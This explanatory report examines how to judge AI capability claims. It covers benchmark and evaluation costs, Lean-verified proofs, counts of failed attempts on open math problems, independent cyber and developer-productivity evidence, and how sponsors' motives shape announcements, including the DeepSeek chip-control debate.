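Bien's podcast job is a small outside check. At list prices, the job cost $1.04 with Opus and between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo. Ergo's cost is a range because the service didn't report its charges for storing earlier text for reuse. Ergo was three to five times cheaper, not the advertised ten. It returned 20 verified links and Opus returned 32, so Ergo was about two to three times cheaper per link. Both models took about 3.7 minutes, although Ergo was 3.5 times as fast in Amazon's own test. One run of one job doesn't disprove an average over many tasks, but it shows that a single user's saving can be far from the advertised one.

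### The cost of o3-preview

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an unreleased OpenAI model, on 100 semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, at about $27 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

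The two modes cost about $35 and $5,200 per solved task. The expensive mode solved about 12 more tasks for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task. People did much better for the money. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%.

The dollar figures for o3-preview are ARC Prize's estimates, not OpenAI's actual spending. The model had no price, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens it used by $80 per million, the price of a later product called o3-pro. Earlier estimates used the price of o1-pro. One row of ARC Prize's table, for the public puzzles, still lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million, apparently left over from the older price. At that rate, the same answers from the same model would have cost about $200 per task in the cheaper mode instead of $27.

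o3-preview's 75.7% run used 335,000 tokens per task. At current output prices, that many tokens would cost $6.70 with Opus 5.5 and about $1 with Ergo, so a model that needed as many tokens for the same score would cost about as much as a person or less. These costs are estimated from list prices, not measured, and newer models may need fewer tokens.

ARC Prize had thought that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, even with high compute. In February 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported an official score of 72.9% at $38.99 per task, less than 1% of the price of o3-preview's expensive mode.

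Land's table also lists a human panel, which scored 100% at $17 per task. Up to ten people tried each puzzle, and the 100% means that at least two of them solved it. A buyer who paid one person $17 per puzzle therefore could not count on a perfect score.

### Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 testers

ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-3 testers $115 per 90-minute session, plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed. Testers attempted about nine games per session, so each attempted game cost about $12.78 before bonuses.

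GPT-6 Astra's maximum-effort runs on the 55 semi-private games cost $17,332 ($315 per game) with OpenAI's own memory features and $26,098 ($475 per game) in the standard harness. Those per-game costs are about 25 and 37 times what a tester was paid.

But people often fail these games. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games succeeded (42%). At that rate, a solved game costs about $30 in session pay plus the $5 bonus, or $35. Astra scored 98.6% with OpenAI's features, so it completed nearly everything and cost about nine times as much as people per solved game. The true ratio for the semi-private games is probably lower, because they are harder and people would fail more of them. ARC Prize also gives the base pay as about $130 in that paper, which would raise the human cost to $39 per solved game.

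The same calculation doesn't work for Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, because the score also penalises extra actions. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the score squares a model's efficiency on each level, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only 25% for that level. Calculating the cost per solved game would require a list of the games Astra finished, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use*, ARC Prize publishes only overall scores for the semi-private set.

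ARC Prize points out that most of the fee for human testers pays for their time and willingness to take part, and that the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy would cost about 0.067 cents per game. A buyer can't hire anyone for that amount, and comparing it with Astra's list price would be unfair because the list price also has to cover chips and staff. The fee is the better comparison, although it leaves out the cost of recruiting people and running a test centre. The testers were also ordinary members of the public, and people with experience of such puzzles might solve more games per session.

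### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of performance falls over time, but not at a steady rate. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. AWS News' *Claude Opus 4.5 now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced a better model at a third of that price, which Amazon Cloud Developers' *Flagship AI Performance at One‑Third Cost* lists as $5 and $25. A year later, Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20. The list price fell by 67% in one step and then by 20% over the following year.

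List prices understate the improvement because later models are also more capable. The size of the gain depends on the task. In Amazon's figures, Ergo, at $1 and $3 per million tokens, scores 65.4% on AI SWE, compared with 40.8% for Opus 4.8, a previous-generation model. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, the two are nearly level, at 86.2 and 86.5. A claim that AI gets cheaper by some factor every year should therefore name the test and the score it holds fixed, and it needs more evidence than a few list prices.

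Costs can also vary without any change in technology. Land's solver cost $38.99 per task on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and $19.69 on the public ones, though it scored similarly on both. AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* reports a large price cut for models already on sale.

Computation per request has risen. In December 2025, heise online's *Amazon AWS* quoted an estimate that a request that used to cost about one cent can cost three to five dollars or more when an agent handles it, because the agent works through many steps. If token prices fell to a third, a $3 request would still cost 100 times as much as the old one. Fortune (2026) reports that fear of runaway spending has led companies to reconsider where they use the most powerful models.

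The cost of the best results on ARC Prize's tests has not fallen steadily either. The table compares the model's cost per attempted task with the cost ARC Prize reported for people.

| Test and system | Score | Model, per task | Person, per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview, cheaper mode (2024) | 75.7% | $27 | $5 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview, expensive mode (2024) | 87.5% | $4,560 | $5 | 912 |
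| ARC-AGI-2, Land's solver (February 2026) | 72.9% | $38.99 | $17 | 2.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's features (September 2026) | 98.6% | $315 | $12.78 | 25 |

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes many moves, while an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle needs one answer, and comparing each model with people corrects for this only roughly. The table is still consistent with the explanation that a kind of task gets cheaper once models can do it, and that developers then use more computation on tasks that models could not do before. A company's bill can therefore rise even if its provider cuts all its list prices.

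### List price, the provider's cost and subsidy

All the dollar figures above use list prices, which are what a customer pays. The provider's own cost covers chips, electricity and staff. The provider may charge more than that cost and earn a margin, or charge less and subsidise its customers, perhaps to win market share. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell which. An 80% price cut could mean that the old price contained a large margin, that serving the model became cheaper, or that the provider has started selling at a loss.

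Competing companies can host open models, which allows a partial check on whether a model's price covers the cost of serving it. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists nine providers for Ergo. Amazon charges $1.00 for a million input tokens and $3.00 for a million output tokens, and the cheapest rival charges $0.90 and $2.70. Another host has no obvious reason to lose money on Amazon's model, so Amazon's price is probably not far below the cost of serving it. But new hosts may also sell at a loss to attract customers, and several of them store the model's numbers in a 4-bit format, which makes it cheaper to run but can change its answers. The licence also requires larger hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Amazon, so their prices could include a fee.

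Closed models have no such competition, and their providers usually keep their costs private. This matters most for forecasts. A customer choosing a model for next month can rely on the list price, but someone arguing that AI will permanently undercut human workers needs to know whether that price covers the provider's cost, because a subsidized price may not last.

### Who can afford to check a claim

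Running costs also determine who can afford to check an announced result. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects cost figures from many evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tests agents under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs (each one attempt at one task) covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per run, but a full benchmark takes many runs, and a single evaluation on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, cost as much as $2,829. PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per evaluation.

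The newest tests can cost far more. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings with each of two harnesses, and the published costs of those 12 runs on the semi-private games add up to about $359,000. Testing one model on one benchmark therefore cost nine times the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's total. To limit the expense, ARC Prize stops a model on any game level where it has used five times as many actions as a human.

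The choice of harness makes these costs hard to predict. Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. Spending more doesn't reliably buy a better result. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and harness scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. Each solved task therefore cost about $13 with the first and $1.36 with the second, a difference that a leaderboard showing only accuracy would miss.

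Single runs are also the cheapest kind of evidence, but they don't show how consistently an agent succeeds. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, one agent completed 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in all of eight runs. Repeating the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's work eight times would cost about $320,000. The project has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability. Hugging Face warns that money now limits academics, journalists and even government safety institutes before technical skill does, which leaves more of the testing to the companies that build the models.

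Evaluators can cut some of the cost. For benchmarks of simple questions, researchers have cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in how models rank, because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the differences between models. For agents, the best method reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. Sharing complete records of runs would also help, since different groups often pay for nearly the same runs and publish only a final score.

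An outsider with a small budget can catch a large exaggeration by testing a random sample of the tasks. If a company claims that its model solves 90% of the tasks, but it solves only 30 of 50 randomly chosen ones under the same conditions, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But a sample of 50 is far too small to test a claim of a two-point lead over a rival.

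## Evidence outside benchmarks: checked proofs, independent tests and field trials

Outsiders can check some results without rerunning a test or trusting whoever announced them. The clearest examples are mathematical proofs written for a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. In Lean, a widely used one, a small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a company's model wrote the proof.

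In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of this kind for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify. Dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of his argument into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

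### What a computer check settles

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company checked the proof. During the run, the agents' platform checked each theorem separately, with the other theorems it relied on assumed to be true. Staff then recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them into a single project to make sure they fitted together. A tool from the organisation that develops Lean confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

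The agents made mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false lemma (a minor supporting theorem), and another found a counterexample. But a false lemma could not have entered the finished proof, because Lean would have rejected any proof of it.

Lean can mark an invalid proof as valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof of the same theorem. Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definition or by running compiled code, and for one text-handling function the two methods gave different answers. This produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's kernel was sound, and the list of assumptions behind the "proof" revealed the problem because it included an extra axiom for trusting the compiled code. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

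The kernel also doesn't check whether a formal statement captures the question people care about. The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line that anyone can compare with the original, but other questions are less clear. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, mentions a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős that uses the word "density". An AI agent disproved the statement for one meaning of the word and proved it for another, and a third version is still open. Both proofs are correct, but whether the agent solved the problem depends on what Erdős meant.

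### What Anthropic disclosed about the run

A valid proof doesn't show how often the model failed, how much people helped or what the work cost. Readers depend on the developer for that information.

| Point | What Anthropic disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Several early attempts failed, and supplied about 7% of the final lines, not counting boilerplate | How many failed, what they cost, and whether Claude had tried and failed to formalise other large theorems |
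| Human guidance | People wrote the one-line goal and no other mathematics or Lean; examples of their comments | The full record of their messages |
| Compute | About six billion output tokens | Input tokens, chips and cost |
| Model | An internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Which model it was |
| Earlier work | The published argument it followed, and 106 files adapted from human projects | |

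The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* multiplies the output tokens by Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million and gets a cost of $300,000, or about $10 per theorem. It calls this an illustration, since nobody paid list price. The figure also leaves out input tokens and, apparently, the failed attempts.

The published comments from staff were short remarks on priorities, such as a request to finish one section soon. People contributed more before the run, when mathematicians found the proof and explained it in print, and a team of researchers designed the platform that kept the agents organised. The Next Web argues that this platform was the only difference between failure and success. Anthropic says the effort succeeded after the switch, but it describes no controlled comparison, so other changes may have helped.

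Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code, looked for signs of cheating and found none. He said that the proof adds nothing to the mathematics, since he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles was right. He thinks the achievement is that AI can now formalise thousands of pages of existing literature. The run is therefore strong evidence that AI can translate and complete known arguments, but showing that it can find new ones requires previously unsolved problems.

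### The missing denominator

AI systems have solved many such problems in 2026. On 1 August, for example, OpenAI published AI results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", citing a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao observed that developers announce successes but not failures.

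Suppose a company announces that its model solved ten problems. If the model tried 12, its success rate was 83% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 98%), and at $300 per attempt, each solution cost $360. If it tried 1,000, its success rate was 1% (about 0.5% to 1.8%), and each solution cost $30,000. The ten theorems are equally true and useful to mathematicians either way. But if a new problem resembles the ones the company tried, the model will probably solve it in the first case and fail in the second.

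The number of problems isn't always enough to interpret a success rate, because a company may have tried each problem many times or picked ones that looked easy. The rate is more useful when the company also reports every attempt and how it chose the problems.

### Problems fixed in advance

FrontierMath Erdős provides such a denominator, with 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, tried to pick the most interesting and difficult ones. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

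GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. Bloom had required that each problem be one whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, so resolving even 3% of them is remarkable. The expected cost per resolution was about $10,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. This raised the number of conjectures resolved to five, at a cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Astra resolved one of the original two in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those successes were not luck. It resolved two of the later three in only one of three attempts each. Another 56 conjectures remained unresolved after a total of 172 attempts.

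These figures show how much a true announcement can leave out. Astra's cheapest resolution cost $47, so a company could have truthfully reported that its model settled an open Erdős problem for $47 in five hours.

The success rate also depends on who chose the problems, as a comparison of several sets shows.

| Set of problems | How people chose them | Tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | Bloom, for interest and difficulty | 68 | 2 |
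| FrontierMath Erdős, including extra attempts | The same set | 68 | 5 |
| Erdős statements in a public Lean library | Whatever contributors had already formalised | 353 | 9 |
| First Proof, second round | Mathematicians, from their own solved but unpublished research | 10 | 7 |

First Proof's 70% is not directly comparable with the others. Its problems all had short proofs, four AI systems tried each one, and a problem counted as solved if any system's answer passed. Human referees judged the answers, so models did not have to write proofs in Lean. Having to use Lean probably lowers scores on FrontierMath Erdős, because a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while formalising standard results that Lean's library lacks.

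Epoch's older collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a particular mathematical object. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that working mathematicians proposed the problems and that each had resisted serious attempts. Epoch expanded the set to 50 in July 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom quote an estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems may have no solution of the required kind, so a perfect score may be impossible.

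A fixed list of problems can still change after the results come in. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported an AI solution to a conjecture that two mathematicians had failed to prove since 2019. Epoch later removed the problem because it no longer considered the conjecture notable enough. Removing it may have been right, but it takes a success out of the record. In June, Epoch also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on the collection's website, which makes it harder to tell how many attempts were made in total.

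### How much people steered

Even when every attempt is counted, "solved by AI" can describe very different divisions of labour between people and AI. Epoch used to credit an AI system only when it had worked entirely on its own, and otherwise credited people. In August 2026 it recorded a problem about a group of symmetries called M₂₃ as solved by humans, partly because one of the solvers had said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". In September it added the label "human + AI" for cases in which AI was instrumental but people actively directed it. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions in any analysis that allows only two categories. The count of AI solutions could therefore rise because of the new rule, even if no more problems had been solved.

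In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours (about 20,000 agent-hours) and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times reported in September that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

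If Anthropic's statements are accurate, they rule out the two most obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents. Two groups can also find the same enzyme independently, especially if both search similar data with similar methods. But the statements don't show how much people guided the search, which was Mestre's main doubt. Someone who tells agents which family of enzymes to examine, or picks one candidate from a long list, has done part of the work, even if the agents did all the searching. The instructions, the full list of candidates and a dated log of who selected what would be better evidence than further statements from either side.

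### Independent evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, was a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it, for example to run an attacker's code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both abilities in June and reached a different conclusion about each.

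To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The review also explains why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They were looking either at benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated or at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. An accurate independent test can therefore mislead people who apply its results to a different version of the model.

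The index has weaknesses. Some of its benchmarks allow one attempt, while others count any success in eight, 12 or 16. Several scores came from developers, including Anthropic's result on its own benchmark, where Mythos Preview made one of its largest jumps. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which did not build the model, also found a clear improvement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued progress on short hacking challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks from start to finish in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

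The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because every public benchmark for it was saturated. Epoch instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this rise may be due to higher spending, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search. If spending rose fivefold while reported flaws rose to 3.6 times their old level, the search would have found fewer flaws per dollar than before. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to check this.

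Users of Mythos Preview reported mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged it as capable as elite security researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Curl was a hard test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners and fixed the flaws those scanners found.

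Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview probably raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, so people spend less time checking its reports. Researchers could test this directly by giving an old and a new model the same budget and the same unaudited code, then comparing the confirmed flaws each one found.

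### Randomised trials with developers

A model can pass every test without saving its users time. METR measured the effect of AI on working time in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

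The trial randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, so the slowdown can't be explained by programmers using AI on the harder ones. The trial is also the best evidence that people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. But it covered only early-2025 tools and experts working in familiar code, so it provides little evidence about beginners or current agents.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, but METR thought the true saving was probably larger because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Random assignment can't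 correct for tasks that never enter the trial, and this problem grows as tools become more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI has estimated how often its coding agents complete tasks from its researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's November figures.

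| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The rate in October also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These are real tasks that somebody wanted done, which isn't guaranteed with any benchmark, but they aren't a random sample. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

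According to OpenAI's earlier September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company measured success at the time by having an AI system classify the outcomes and leaving out those the system was unsure about. Suppose the system was unsure about one task in five and the success rate among the rest was 46%. The rate for all tasks could then be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The post also reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so a rate that counts assisted successes would be much higher than one that doesn't.

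The figures don't show how much faster research became, because there is no comparison group working without agents. OpenAI says its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but also that they have much more computing power than in 2025. A METR-style trial inside the company could measure the time saved, if enough researchers agreed to do some tasks without agents. The figures also don't show what a completed task cost. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day.

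### Where benchmarks and field evidence part

Field evidence mostly points in the same direction as benchmarks. OpenAI's rates for long tasks at least doubled in seven months. METR's estimate for returning programmers moved from a slowdown towards a speedup. The only model to succeed on the Erdős problems also leads on many benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find fast progress in the skills needed for AI research, and add that these skills are getting harder to measure.

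Benchmark and company figures differ much more on how long a task an AI system can handle reliably. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

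The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from an index of other tests, and OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take a person instead of timing anyone. But measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the design of the tasks is a plausible reason for it.

In a podcast by Epoch AI, Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code. The model has full documentation and can compare its output with the original's any number of times. Models completed a task that he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. A researcher's request to an agent rarely comes with a finished answer to compare against, and part of the job is often to work out what the researcher wants. Benchmark estimates are therefore a better guide to performance on tasks with precise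 specifications and automatic checks. A manager deciding which ordinary research tasks to give to an agent should start from the lower field rates for that type of work.

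## Evidence about motives: who gains from a claim and its policy message

Companies, their rivals and government officials all make claims about AI that would benefit them if believed. A reader who knows who gains from a claim can judge how likely they were to make it, but not whether it is true. A company with a reason to exaggerate may still have a model as good as it says, and may have built it because it hoped to profit.

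Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a motive should matter:

P(true | announced) = P(true) × P(announced | true) / [P(true) × P(announced | true) + P(false) × P(announced | false)]

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 0.3 chance of being true before any announcement, and thinks the company would announce it with probability 0.9 if it were true. If the company would announce a false claim with probability 0.3, the reader's belief should rise to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or 0.56. If that probability is 0.8, it should rise only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or 0.33. In the second case, the announcement is very weak evidence for the claim, but it would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to announce it when it was false than when it was true.

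Independent evidence soon outweighs evidence about motives. Suppose an outside laboratory repeats the test, and the model would pass with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. If the model passes, a reader's belief in the claim should rise to 0.92 for the first company and 0.82 for the second. Motives therefore matter most before anyone has checked a claim, when a reader has to decide what to check first.

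### Cheap talk, costly signals and admissions

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker faces no penalty for making it, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such talk can convey. To adapt its main example to AI, suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, only the company knows it, and the company wants the public to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. Exact figures from the company are then useless, because it would inflate them and the public would expect it to.

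The company can credibly convey only whether quality is below or above 0.3. Readers guess 0.15 if they hear "low" and 0.65 if they hear "high". A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. It prefers "low" if its model is below 0.3 and "high" if its model is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wants the public to overrate its model by 0.25 or more, readers learn nothing from what it says.

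A signal is more credible if it is harder for a liar to send than for an honest speaker. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence gave the example of employers who would pay able workers 2 and others 1 but can't tell them apart. Suppose a diploma costs an able worker 0.75 and anyone else 1.5. Since a diploma raises pay by 1, only able workers will get one, so it identifies them even if they learned nothing. An AI company can send a similar signal by letting outsiders test its model on problems that are new to it, since the company risks little if its claim is true but a lot of embarrassment if it is false. An expensive launch event isn't evidence for the claim, because it costs the same whether or not the claim is true.

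Under Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3), US courts apply a related idea and can admit an unavailable witness's earlier statement if it was so contrary to the witness's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Amazon's report that Claude Opus 5.5 beat Amazon's own Ergo model on Amazon's coding test is more credible because it goes against the company's interests. But a statement can harm one interest and serve another. A company that calls its model dangerous may lose some customers while persuading investors that the model is powerful.

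### How sponsorship shifts published results

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on how financial interests affect published findings, because manufacturers pay for some studies of drugs and medical devices and others pay for the rest. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) compared the two groups in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

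The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Only six papers had measured this.

Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference between industry-funded and other drug studies. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) mentions that a sponsor can influence a study through its questions and design. For example, it can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. An AI company can similarly compare its model with a rival's year-old score or choose a harness that suits its own model.

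The ratio doesn't measure how much sponsors exaggerate. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 of the review's 75 papers covered the size of the benefit but differed too much in methods and results to be combined. Some of the gap may also arise because companies pay for large trials mainly when they already expect a product to work.

The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI, but the figure of 1.27 does not. AI companies face fewer controls than drug makers, who often have to register a trial before it starts and submit the results to a regulator. That could make the bias in AI announcements larger. But outsiders can rerun many AI tests within days of a release, while repeating a drug trial can take years, so an exaggerated AI score is more likely to be exposed.

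### Bootleggers and Baptists

People can support an announcement's policy message for very different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists* summarises his example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Churchgoers who opposed drinking supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

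The churchgoers can be right about alcohol even if bootleggers profit from the law. That profit is a reason to look closely at the law's details. A rule meant to reduce drinking would also act against illegal sellers, while one shaped by bootleggers would close only the licensed shops. Yandle called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it is limited when applied to AI because the same person can be both sincere and self-interested, and an outsider usually can't tell how much each motive contributes.

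### DeepSeek's low cost and the case for chip controls

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value. Many investors had concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips if a good model cost only $5.6 million to train, which was the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. People then used that figure to argue both for and against US limits on chip exports to China.

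DeepSeek gained customers and a reputation for efficiency from the low figure. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, could in principle have profited by betting against Nvidia, but nobody has shown that it did. The stated chip-hours are plausible based on the physical estimate, the evidence that doesn't depend on DeepSeek's honesty. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because it left out research and experiments. But DeepSeek's own report had listed those exclusions, and listing them made its number less impressive.

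Nvidia needed investors to believe demand for chips would continue, and regulators to believe it had obeyed the rules. It praised DeepSeek's work, said the work complied with export controls, and pointed out that serving such models takes many Nvidia chips. Later events supported its claim about demand. Developers have since bought far more compute, and a November 2026 report puts Nvidia's value at $4.5 trillion.

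Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and gains if Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted that DeepSeek had come close to leading US models in some respects at lower cost, but denied that this weakened the case for export controls. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his estimate that DeepSeek had matched US models "7-10 months older".

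Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, that the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold each year, and that V3 was weaker than the leading US models by a factor of about two in training compute. By his reasoning, a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as a US model from a year earlier. If Sonnet cost $30 million to $50 million, that is about $4 million to $6 million, a range that includes V3's $5.6 million. If costs fell threefold a year instead, the range would be $5 million to $8 million, which still includes V3's cost. But outsiders can't check Sonnet's cost, and the factor of two is Amodei's own judgement.

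Amodei's account may also be incomplete. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether he had deliberately played down R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental forerunner of R1. ARC Prize considered R1-Zero much more important than R1.

On policy, Amodei argued that companies spend the savings from better methods on training more capable models, so access to very large numbers of chips would still decide who led. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argues instead that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently, and that broad controls reduce US companies' sales while doing little for US leadership.

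DeepSeek's success could not settle the debate over chip controls, because each side had an explanation for it. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. He could have said that the controls were working if DeepSeek had failed, and when it succeeded, he said that they mattered even more. If either outcome can be used to support a policy, the outcome is not evidence for it. Judging the controls would require comparing what DeepSeek achieved with what it would have achieved with unlimited chips, which nobody can observe directly.

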